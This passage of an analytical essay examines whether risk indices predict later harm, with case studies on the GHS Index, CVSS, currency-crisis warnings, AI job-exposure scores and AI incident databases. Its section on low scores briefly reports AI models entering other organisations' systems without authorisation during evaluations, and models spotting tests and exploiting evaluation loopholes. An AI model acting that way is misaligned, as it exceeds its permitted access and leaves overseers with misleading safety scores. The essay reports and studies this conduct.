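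Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to remove both effects in a comparison of 183 countries. To deal with missed diagnoses, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. The estimates covered 2020 and 2021 and came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute. To deal with age, they calculated a ratio for each country:

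ratio = excess deaths / Σ(US COVID-19 death rate at age i × the country's population at age i)

The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had with American death rates at every age. Suppose two countries each have ten million people and 20,000 excess deaths. If American rates would produce 40,000 deaths in the older country and 8,000 in the younger one, their ratios are 0.5 and 2.5, although their crude excess death rates are identical.

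Before the age adjustment, the index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths (r = 0.11). After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, the direction people would expect from the index's name. With national income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, a sizeable difference given the worldwide average of 1.79.

Ledesma and colleagues kept the index the same but changed the outcome they compared it with. Changing the outcome can make a failed index look successful as easily as changing the weights can. The change was a legitimate correction only if the reasons for it were good regardless of the result.

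Epidemiologists routinely adjust death rates for age by applying the same formula to every country. In this case, the choice of reference country made almost no difference to the adjustment. Ratios based on death rates from 21 other countries correlated at 0.98 or higher with those based on American rates. All 22 countries are in Europe, North America or north-east Asia, so the check does not show how death rates from a poor country would have affected the ratios.

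The correction for missed deaths also had a testable implication. If well-prepared countries look worse because they count better, they should report a larger share of their infections and deaths. Ledesma and other researchers found this in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024). The index had no clear relation to reported cases in the first 100 days after a country's first case, but each 10% increase in the index was associated with 13.5% fewer estimated infections. This evidence is not fully independent, because the measure of how completely deaths were reported itself relies on estimated excess deaths.

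The case for a correction is weaker because it depends on which estimate of excess deaths is used. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, the relation between the index and mortality disappeared. They note that both sources rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, which is a reason to prefer the IHME figures. But many countries lack complete death records, so the figures for those countries come from a statistical model. If such a model uses features like the quality of health care, its estimates will tend to agree with an index that scores the same features.

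The age adjustment seems justified, and it removes the finding that preparedness was associated with more deaths. Whether preparedness was associated with fewer deaths depends on which estimate of excess deaths is used. Ledesma and colleagues write that their analysis "confirms" the expected relationship, but that claim is stronger than their own check with the other two sources supports. Some of them worked for NTI, one of the index's publishers. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, but it would have been more convincing if they had named the estimate before seeing the results.

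The whole index also correlated less strongly with the mortality ratio (−0.39) than did its risk environment category (−0.59) or the single measure of government effectiveness (−0.60). Risk environment, which had the smallest weight in 2019, was the only category that kept its relation to mortality under all three sets of estimates. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since Ledesma and colleagues examined 57 measures and the strongest of 57 correlations will usually overstate the true relation. Still, a general measure of good government is probably the right baseline for testing whether an index of health security adds anything.

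The main analysis uses the 2021 edition of the index, whose framework the publishers had revised after the pandemic began. According to the publishers' website, GHS Index, the number of questions rose from 140 to 171. Ledesma and colleagues report nearly identical results with the 2019 edition, but the publishers also recalculated the 2019 scores under the new framework. "The 2019 edition" can therefore mean the original scores or the recalculated ones, and only the original scores existed before the pandemic. Anyone testing an index has to name the *vintage* they use, meaning the index exactly as it stood on a given date. The edition can't explain the reversal from 0.11 to −0.39, because both figures come from the same scores.

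The publishers responded differently to the index's failure and success. In December 2021 they wrote on their website (GHS Index (2021)) that the index measures capacities and cannot predict how leaders will use them in a crisis, which is a reasonable limit. Two years later they reported on the same site, under the heading *GHS Index Instrumental in Study Determining Pandemic Preparedness Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality Rates*, that the vast majority of well-prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones. If death rates can be used to support the index, unfavourable ones must count too. The United States still had the highest score, but its age-adjusted ratio was only the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries.

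### A severity score used as a measure of risk

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives each software flaw a base score from 0 to 10. Version 2, which was in use when researchers ran the best-known test of the system, calculates it as

base score = 1.176 × (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5)

and rounds to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores zero. Impact covers what an attacker could do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. Exploitability covers how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, how complicated the attack is and whether it requires logging in. Both run from 0 to 10.

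Quite different flaws can get similar scores. A flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet, but that allows only partial damage, has an impact of 6.44 and an exploitability of 10, for a score of 7.5. A flaw that gives complete control of a machine, but only to someone who already has access to it, has an impact of 10 and an exploitability of 3.95, for a score of 7.2. The security researcher Dave Aitel referred to this kind of loss of information in the title of a 2019 mailing-list post, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*.

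The experts who wrote version 2 did not fit the numbers in the formula to data on attacks. According to a history of that version by its working group, CVSS-SIG, statisticians from a US government institute reviewed the calculations and were concerned that too many flaws received the same few scores and that few received high ones. The group adjusted the formulas to spread the scores out, which makes a long list easier to sort but doesn't make the order more accurate.

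Many organisations nevertheless use the score to decide which flaws to fix. For example, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards requires them to fix flaws that score 4 or more (*Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity*, 2018). Such a rule assumes that attackers are more likely to use flaws with higher scores, or at least that fixing those flaws first prevents more harm.

*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) tested this assumption with a method from medicine. To find out whether smoking causes cancer, a researcher can start with cancer patients, find similar people without cancer, and compare how many in each group smoked. Allodi and Massacci started with flaws that attackers had exploited, according to records from the security company Symantec, and compared their scores with those of similar flaws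 without recorded attacks.

The comparison group shows whether a high score distinguishes exploited flaws from similar ones that nobody exploited. Suppose that 90 out of 100 exploited flaws have a high score, and so do 87 out of 100 unexploited ones. The score's *sensitivity*, the share of real dangers that it catches, is 90%, but its *specificity*, the share of harmless cases that it rules out, is only 13%. A company that repaired every flaw with a high score would do nearly as much work as if it repaired them all.

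Allodi and Massacci found that repairing a software flaw just because it had a high score was no better than choosing flaws at random. Their preprint, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), describes the resulting reduction in risk as negligible. Repairing flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration of an attack reduced risk somewhat more. Repairing flaws for which an attack was sold on the black market reduced risk the most, by about as much as wearing a seat belt does in a car. A preliminary study from 2012 had found low specificity in every data set they tried.

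Symantec could record only attacks that its products recognised. Mass attacks with tools sold on the black market are probably easier to recognise than an intelligence agency's attack on a single target, so the outcome data may favour the black-market signal. Mass attacks are also the more common danger for most companies.

In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues criticised the formula itself. People score a flaw by choosing from ordered labels, such as low, medium and high. The formula converts these labels to numbers, then multiplies and adds them. Spring and colleagues found no adequate justification for the numbers or the arithmetic. The Future of Life Institute's conversion of letter grades has the same weakness, although CVSS combines more labels in a more complicated way. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2021) presents Spring and colleagues' alternative,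 which uses decision trees to get from facts about a flaw to an action without a weighted sum.

One of these critics, Art Manion, had helped to develop the system. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute also argued that too many organisations treat the base score as the risk a flaw poses to them.

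Defenders of CVSS usually say that it measures severity and was never meant to measure the likelihood of an attack. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* describes it as a framework for communicating "the characteristics and severity of software vulnerabilities". Allodi accepts the distinction in his doctoral thesis and blames industry for using a measure of severity as if every flaw were equally likely to be attacked.

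The defence is fair but limited. A severity score is useful if attackers are equally likely to exploit any flaw, and it isn't wrong just because they prefer some flaws to others. The test by Allodi and Massacci refuted a policy of ranking flaws by base score, which came mostly from the score's users. A separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System now estimates the likelihood of attack.

But the defence leaves severity untested. If the score measures severity, flaws rated 9 should cause more damage than flaws rated 5 once attackers use them. Researchers could check this against records of the damage from each attack, but victims often keep those records private. The label "exploitability" also weakens the defence, since many readers will take it to mean how likely an attack is. Exploitability makes up 40% of the formula in version 2, so a critic can reasonably ask why a pure measure of severity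 should include it.

### Warning signals before the Asian crisis

In a currency crisis, a country's exchange rate collapses or the central bank spends much of its foreign reserves defending the currency. Economists had many past crises to learn from, so they could choose weights from data instead of asking experts.

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a system that tracks monthly indicators such as exports and the exchange rate. When an indicator crosses a threshold, it signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months. The paper combined the monthly fall in the currency and the monthly loss of reserves into one measure of pressure, and defined a crisis as a rise in this measure to more than three standard deviations above its average.

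To judge an indicator, they compared its false signals with its correct ones:

noise-to-signal ratio = (share of calm months with a signal) / (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)

A month is "pre-crisis" if a crisis follows within 24 months, and calm otherwise. If an indicator signals in 15% of calm months and 30% of pre-crisis months, its ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 or more means the indicator is useless as a warning. Kaminsky later built a composite that weights each signalling indicator by the inverse of its ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 gives a weight of 2.

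Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how well this system and two others would have served someone using them in late 1996. They re-estimated this system on data up to April 1995, because nobody in early 1997 could know whether a crisis would follow a later signal within 24 months. An overvalued exchange rate had the best ratio, 0.25, which gives it a weight of 4. Slow export growth had a ratio of 0.60 and a weight of about 1.7. Berg and Pattillo then converted the composite into probabilities based on how often crises had followed each value.

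The test covered 23 countries from May 1995 to December 1996, or 460 country-months. In the table, an alarm is an estimated probability above 25%.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

The system raised an alarm in only a quarter of the pre-crisis months. A crisis followed 37% of its alarms, compared with 24% of months without an alarm. With an alarm threshold of 50%, five of its six alarms were correct, but it missed 96% of the pre-crisis months.

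Berg and Pattillo report that the difference between months with and without an alarm is statistically significant. But consecutive months in one country share almost the same 24-month window, so 460 country-months contain much less information than 460 independent trials. Their comparison across countries avoids this problem. They ranked the 23 countries by average estimated probability during 1996 and by how severe their crises were in 1997. The two rankings correlated at 0.54, which would be very unlikely by chance.

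Even so, the system ranked Thailand, where the crisis began, only 16th on predicted risk, although its crisis was the most severe of the 23. Indonesia was third in severity but 18th on predicted risk. The Philippines had the highest predicted risk and came eighth in severity.

The other two models did worse. Frankel and Rose had estimated the probability of a currency crash from annual data on more than 100 developing countries. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had used a more complicated formula to explain why the 1994 Mexican crisis spread to some countries but not others.

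| Model | Countries compared in 1997 | Rank correlation with actual severity |
|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, weighted composite | 23 | 0.54 |
| Frankel and Rose | 13 | 0.33 |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, original form | 23 | 0.11 |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, best variant | 23 | 0.23 |

The result for Frankel and Rose is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because a rank correlation across 13 countries has to reach about 0.56 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Frankel and Rose also defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% in a currency over a year, measured with annual data. The Asian devaluations came so late in 1997 that none of the countries met this definition that year, so Berg and Pattillo had to compare the forecasts with the size of each devaluation instead.

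The third model is the clearest example of how fitted weights can fail. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco fitted seven coefficients to data from 20 countries, and their model explained 69% of the variation in how hard the Mexican crisis had hit them. When Berg and Pattillo used revised data and added three countries, the model explained 44% of the variation for the same crisis. Even the best variant explained only 5% of the variation in 1997.

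Tornell then published a slightly different model that seemed to fix the failure. Its coefficients, fitted only to data from the Mexican crisis, predicted the crises of 1997 well. But he chose the model's form after 1997, when he could see which forms worked. Berg and Pattillo therefore argue that only crises that occur after a model is designed can test it properly. They cite other researchers who found that Tornell's model predicted the crises of 1998 poorly.

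The most successful forecast also has a weakness by that standard. Berg and Pattillo describe all three models as designed before 1997, but they took the rule for weighting the signals from a paper Kaminsky published in 1998. The rule is simple and uses only each indicator's earlier record, so it leaves little room to fit the Asian crises. Still, a strict reader would count the indicators and thresholds as tested, but the composite as only partly tested.

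Without a pass mark, Berg and Pattillo's own verdict also shifted. The abstract of their working paper, Pattillo and Berg (1998), calls the results "mixed but somewhat encouraging" and says that one model provides useful forecasts. The 1999 version calls the same model's forecasts somewhat informative but not reliable. In the Federal Reserve paper *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Hali Edison judged that the system anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses.

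Later crises were a tougher test. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) began tracking several warning models in 1999. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, report that one model with a long forecasting horizon did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and analysts' risk scores. The evidence on another long-horizon model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally performed poorly. The comparison with analysts is more useful than the one with guesswork, and it took years of forecasts to establish the result.

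### What made the tests possible

All three tests needed many units to compare. The health index had 183 countries, the currency models had 23, and the databases of software flaws held thousands of entries. But all 183 countries faced the same virus, and the Asian crises spread from one country to the next. Even if the index ranks countries well for COVID-19, it may rank them badly for a disease that kills mostly children. Attacks on software come from many people with different aims, so thousands of flaws provide a broader test than one pandemic.

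The tests also depended on dated records of both the data and the formula. Kaminsky and her colleagues had found 12 useful indicators, but when Berg and Pattillo repeated the calculation for the same countries and period, only eight had a ratio below 1. They attribute some of the difference to later revisions of the official statistics, and warn that seemingly small revisions can strongly influence the results. A publisher who archives only the weights may therefore be unable to reproduce its own index a few years later.

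In each case, people outside the project counted the outcomes. Symantec recorded attacks to protect its customers, and governments recorded exchange rates for their own purposes. Outside counting prevents publishers from shaping the count to suit their index, but a researcher can still choose between several counts, as with the three estimates of excess deaths.

The currency system had an advantage over the other two because its makers had defined a crisis and said how soon one should follow a signal. Its defenders could not claim that it was never meant to predict Thailand's 1997 currency crisis. Defenders of the health index could answer a bad result by saying that it measured capacity, and defenders of CVSS could say that it measured severity.

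## What AI risk indices can be checked against so far

Nobody seems to have published a test of an AI risk index against later harm, though researchers have done so for the health, software and currency indices. None of the five composites compared earlier has a published test of this kind. A company may have run one privately, but readers cannot check it.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Suppose a model fails to refuse 1% of harmful requests in each of two categories. If one category makes up 0.01% of conversations and the other 5%, the model will produce one harmful answer per million conversations in the first and 500 in the second. These estimates of harmful answers are more informative than two equal failure rates, but they don't measure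 the harm that results.

The closest thing to a real test is in the labour market, where researchers can now check an index fixed in 2023 against more than three years of employment data.

### Exposure scores and young workers' jobs

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored occupations by how much of their work a language model could speed up. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted thousands of tasks into classes. A task is E1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, E2 if that would require extra software built around the model, and E0 otherwise. An occupation's score is

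β = (share of tasks in E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks in E2)

with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, three in E1 and four in E2, its score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

This is a small composite index with two indicators and fixed weights. Eloundou and colleagues gave E2 less than full weight because companies have to invest in additional tools before they can use AI for those tasks. That is a reason for a weight below 1, but not for 0.5 in particular. They reported that about 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed with a weight of 0, 19% with 0.5 and 49% with 1.

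The 2023 paper's definition of exposure covers tools that help workers as well as tools that replace them, and the paper did not predict job losses or when companies would adopt the technology. Employment figures therefore cannot refute its original claim, though they can test the later use of the score as a guide to whose jobs AI is affecting.

Several research teams have since joined exposure scores to employment records, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), combined GPT-4's version of β with payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers'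 employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. A 2023 prediction that exposed occupations would lose workers would have been wrong overall but right for the youngest workers. The 2023 paper contains no prediction about that age group.

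Luck is a poor explanation for the gap among the youngest workers, even though searching through age groups could produce a gap by chance. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues directly compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for these workers was about five times its standard error. The harder problem is that exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. The table shows how the gap changes when the comparison allows for some of those differences.

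| Held constant | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth minus least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

With all three held constant, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. But this may not be the right comparison. If AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, holding education constant removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both readings and present their results as descriptive, not causal.

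The headline statistic also changed. Earlier versions of the paper reported relative declines of 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The current version reports a simpler measure, which shows a 19% relative decline. Comparing only the headlines would overstate how much the gap grew, because the paper also reports that the new measure was 15% in July 2025. The growth from 15% to 19% is the closest thing in the record to an out-of-sample test, because it happened after the first version had identified the pattern. It is a modest test, since an existing gap will often persist for a while whatever caused it.

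### Remote work as the score to beat

An AI risk index should predict outcomes better than simpler measures do, including whether a job can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do remotely. Across occupations, the rank correlation between β and a measure of remote-work exposure is 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

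Remote work could reduce junior hiring even without AI, because new workers are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when they work apart from their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In separate analyses, an increase of two standard deviations in either AI exposure or remote-work exposure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

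Other evidence also suggests this. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2023 exposure scores and reports that unemployment risk also worsened before the release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

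AI cannot have started a decline that began before companies had the tools, but it could have prolonged or deepened it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some divergence before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, but argue that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it. They also found that young workers' employment declined where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it as an aid. Remote work does not obviously explain that difference.

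The two teams get different results even with the same measure of remote work. Controlling for it removes most of the AI effect for Lambert and Schindler but reduces the gap in the payroll data only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Some of this difference may arise because the teams measure different outcomes. One counts employed people aged 22 to 25, and the other calculates the share of new hires who are junior, judged by the position and the person's work history. The overlap between the scores also makes the question hard to settle with any data of this kind, because when two predictors correlate at 0.77, the standard error on each one's separate effect is about 1.6 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

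On this evidence, β identified in advance a group of occupations where young workers later fared badly. It is still unclear whether it did so because it measures AI exposure.

### Whether anyone tested the 0.5

Most of these studies take the weight of 0.5 on E2 as given. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat their analysis with other exposure measures, but that replaces the whole index and does not show whether 0.5 was a good choice. The weight can change which of two occupations ranks as more exposed. Suppose one has 30% of its tasks in E1 and 10% in E2, and another has 10% in E1 and 60% in E2. At a weight of 0.5, the first scores 0.35 and the second 0.40, but the first scores higher at any weight below 0.4.

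In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied the weight and compared the resulting scores with how much people use Claude for each occupation's work. These are their results for the 2023 ratings.

| Weight on E2 | US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 | Correlation with Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 0.511 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 0.630 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 0.640 |
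| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 0.613 |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 0.582 |

The original weight has the highest correlation of the five, but this is only limited support for it. A weight of 0.25 does almost as well and puts less than a third as many workers above the line, and the measure of use is partly built from the index. Anthropic counts a task as used only if the 2023 ratings gave it a score of at least 0.5, so a task in E0 scores zero however often people use Claude for it.

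A fairer comparison looks only at tasks that pass this filter, those in E1 and E2. Among these, the 2023 ratings have an AUC of 0.543, barely better than chance. Because the score has only two values here, this means that the share of E1 tasks was about nine percentage points higher among tasks with recorded use than among tasks without it. Data on how people use Claude therefore give little support for counting an E1 task as twice as exposed as an E2 task, although Claude is only one product and use is not the same as job loss.

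Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data could settle the weight, because it expresses how much credit to give to potential that companies have not yet realised. This is right if the index is meant to describe potential. If someone uses it to predict employment, a researcher could test the weight by estimating the effects of E1 and E2 tasks separately. For example, if moving all of an occupation's tasks from E0 to E1 was associated with a 40% fall in junior employment, and moving them from E0 to E2 with a 10% fall, the weight that best predicts employment would be 0.25. Remote work would complicate this estimate too, but the question is empirical, and there seems to be no published answer.

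Mouchel and colleagues also had seven newer AI models rate the tasks again, and tried both equal and fitted weights for combining the ratings. Fitting the weights to Claude use raised the correlation across occupations from 0.662 to 0.686, but the rank correlation only from 0.700 to 0.702. About half of the fitted weight went to a single model, largely because it gave the lowest ratings and over 92% of tasks had no recorded use. The new ratings made a much bigger difference than fitting the weights, and debating only the 0.5 weight would miss most of it. With fitted weights, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

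### Biology scores and a laboratory trial

Biological risk has no comparable record of outcomes, but researchers can measure an earlier step, such as whether AI helps inexperienced people do laboratory work.

In Concordia AI's report for the third quarter of 2025, four models outperformed human experts at troubleshooting written laboratory protocols, and two did so at planning cloning experiments. Results like these raise the capability part of a biological risk index.

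Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models and some with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial shows that expert-level answers did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not establish that the benchmarks exaggerated the danger. Its nine successes in total are too few to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group, so AI could have doubled the success rate. A trial of this size would have detected a doubling at most about one time in four. AI would have had to raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 22% for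 the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The participants also used models from mid-2025, and later models may be better at guiding someone through practical work. A result for novices does not apply to trained biologists, who might get more from the same advice because they can already carry it out.

A risk index ranks models, so testing one requires comparing how much models with different scores help people. A trial of this design compares people with AI to people without it, so even a much larger one would not test an index. If 6.6% of participants succeeded with one model and 13.2% with another, researchers would need about 320 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recording how far each participant got, not just who finished, would probably reduce that number. Easier tasks probably would too, but success at them would be less relevant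 to the harm the index covers.

### Low scores and unauthorised access

Concordia AI's report also rated the GPT and Claude model families as consistently low-risk in all four of its domains, including cyber offence and loss of control. In 2026 their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that some of their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security evaluations.

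Comparing these two facts only illustrates how the index might be checked. The comparison makes the index look badly wrong, but it is weak evidence because Concordia AI did not predict how many such incidents either company would have.

Concordia AI scored models that were available in 2025, while the incidents involved newer and more capable ones. A low score for a 2025 model doesn't apply to later models in the same family. But a publisher that describes whole families as low-risk encourages readers to expect the same of later models, so printing an expiry date beside each score would help.

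The behaviour also differed from what the index tests. Concordia AI combines capability scores with safety scores from tests such as whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers honestly. A model can refuse to help a criminal and still go beyond the systems it has permission to use when working as an agent on an assigned task. It is fair to criticise an index for omitting this behaviour, but the omission is a gap in coverage and doesn't show that the index measured something incorrectly. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so even a test of the right behaviour may give an unsafe model a reassuring score.

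The most serious obstacle is that nobody knows the rates for other developers. Consider two invented companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised entries per million hours of agent use | 2 | 10 |
| Millions of hours | 50 | 2 |
| Entries | 100 | 20 |
| Share that the company discloses | 80% | 10% |
| Entries that the public hears about | 80 | 2 |

The public would hear about forty times as many cases from A, although B's agents are five times as likely to break in during an hour of use. OpenAI and Anthropic may or may not resemble A. The incidents can't be used to judge whether Concordia AI ranked the families correctly without data on hours of use and a common duty to disclose.

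They do show that a model with a low risk score can still do something seriously wrong, which a careless reader of the scores might rule out. To refute the ranking itself, a critic would need comparable figures for the model families that scored worse.

### What incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents seem to offer the missing independent count. The best known include the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports and submissions from the public, and the OECD's incident monitor.

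The number of AI incidents a researcher counts depends heavily on the database they choose. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected, after removing duplicates, 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or could plausibly have harmed a child. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC database and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Anyone who tests an index against incident counts should therefore name the database before seeing the totals.

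An event entered the collection only if it became public through a credible source, such as a lawsuit, a regulator or a newspaper. This requirement favours harms that are dramatic, visible and easy to attribute to AI. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice and the person recovers slowly at home, probably nobody files a report. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

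People also have to classify the event each report describes. When two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong, on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the usual convention, only values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional. Even an index that predicted one type of failure perfectly would appear to make mistakes if the records misclassified some of those failures.

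One of those provisional findings is a problem for indices made of model tests. Harm to children appeared most often alongside misuse, poor governance and problems with how an organisation had deployed the system, and less often alongside defects in the model. In one case, a weapons detector at a US school mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The model's error was ordinary, but the harm was serious because no person checked the alert before the police responded. A model that scored better on an image-recognition test would make fewer such errors, but its score would not show which schools had a person checking the alerts.

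### Incidents without a denominator

The number of recorded AI incidents is rising quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from Stanford's AI Index of 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls these severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and laws require reports only of very serious events. Both are plausible reasons for the counts to be too low, but they don't explain the rise, which could come from more harm, more use of AI or more attention from journalists.

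Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to separate harm from use. Many of them work in insurance, where premiums depend on the number of losses per unit of activity. They built an incident index from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a use index from user numbers, messages, computation and business spending. All the series have equal weight except business spending, which counts double. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the use index to 19.3 times. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, while Stanford's count more than doubled.

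Trout and colleagues checked whether any one series was responsible for the fall in the ratio. When they left out each series in turn, the 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. The ratio also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. It rose sharply in the other version, which left out the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits and so used only the companies' own disclosures. They attribute the rise partly to missing company data for 2023, and they are probably right. Even so, the fall depends on records from the press, the public and the courts.

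Those records could all share a bias, which leaving some of them out would not reveal. Journalists may cover the first few cases of a new kind of failure but ignore later ones. If the rate of harm per use had stayed the same but the share of incidents recorded had dropped from 10% to 2%, the ratio would have fallen by the same 80%. Some of the company figures are also hard to interpret as harm, because a company that bans more accounts may have more dangerous users or a better system for catching them.

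Trout and colleagues warn that their data cannot give an absolute incident rate. Their ratio is still more informative than a bare count, and makes it harder to argue from incident totals alone that AI is becoming more dangerous per use. But because the ratio covers the whole industry, it cannot show whether models with high risk scores cause more incidents than models with low ones. That would require the same figures for each model.

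### An index made of harm records

TeenAegis, a company that sells online protection for teenagers, has built an index directly from records of harm. Its AI Harm Index scores ten AI platforms on the danger they pose to young people, with higher scores meaning more danger. According to the company's press release (TeenAegis, 2026), the scores draw on reports to a US centre for missing and exploited children, enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, court filings and independent research. Character.AI scored 8.2, Grok and DeepSeek 7.8 each, Claude 3.5 and ChatGPT 3.2.

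Building an index from harm records avoids assuming that test scores have anything to do with real children. But the index then summarizes the past, so the same records cannot also be used to confirm it.

The release gives no weights or formula, so readers cannot tell how many reports count as much as one lawsuit. It describes Character.AI as the only platform in the "Critical" tier but also labels Grok and DeepSeek "Critical". It names ChatGPT "Most Improved" but gives no earlier score for comparison, even though this was the announcement that launched the index.

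Missing denominators affect this index too. A platform with more young users will tend to have more reports and lawsuits, even if each user is safer. Companies themselves file many of the reports about exploited children, so a company that searches its service thoroughly can look worse than one that hardly searches. The release acknowledges that reports across the sector have risen because of both wider adoption and better detection, but does not explain how the scores allow for either.

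TeenAegis could quite easily turn the index into a prediction. It could freeze the April 2026 scores, publish the formula behind them, and predict that platforms with higher scores will have more new cases per million young users over the following year. With ten platforms, the test would detect only a strong relation. The score would also have to predict new cases better than a ranking by last year's cases alone.

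Outsiders do not know how many young users there are. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* describes the opposite kind of index, one based on tests of models, but outsiders lack data there too. KORA asks AI companies to share anonymised data on what children ask and when they show distress, which only the companies can currently see.

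## How changing weights after the fact removes the test

Once usable records of AI harm exist, a publisher can test its index against them or change the index to match them. In the invented example, the laboratory's equal weights put Q above P, and the laboratory predicted that harm would follow that order. Suppose the harm records at the end of the year put P first, Q second and R last. The laboratory then changes the weights for cyber, biology and deception to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives P 57.5, Q 50 and R 26.25, the same order as in the records.

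The laboratory could have matched the opposite record just as easily. P's lead over Q is

40w₁ − 40w₂ − 10w₃

so P ranks higher whenever the cyber weight exceeds the biology weight by more than a quarter of the deception weight. If Q had done more harm, the laboratory would have kept its equal weights and announced a success. A reader who knew this could have said in January that the index would end the year with P and Q in the right order. When it does, the reader learns nothing about the index.

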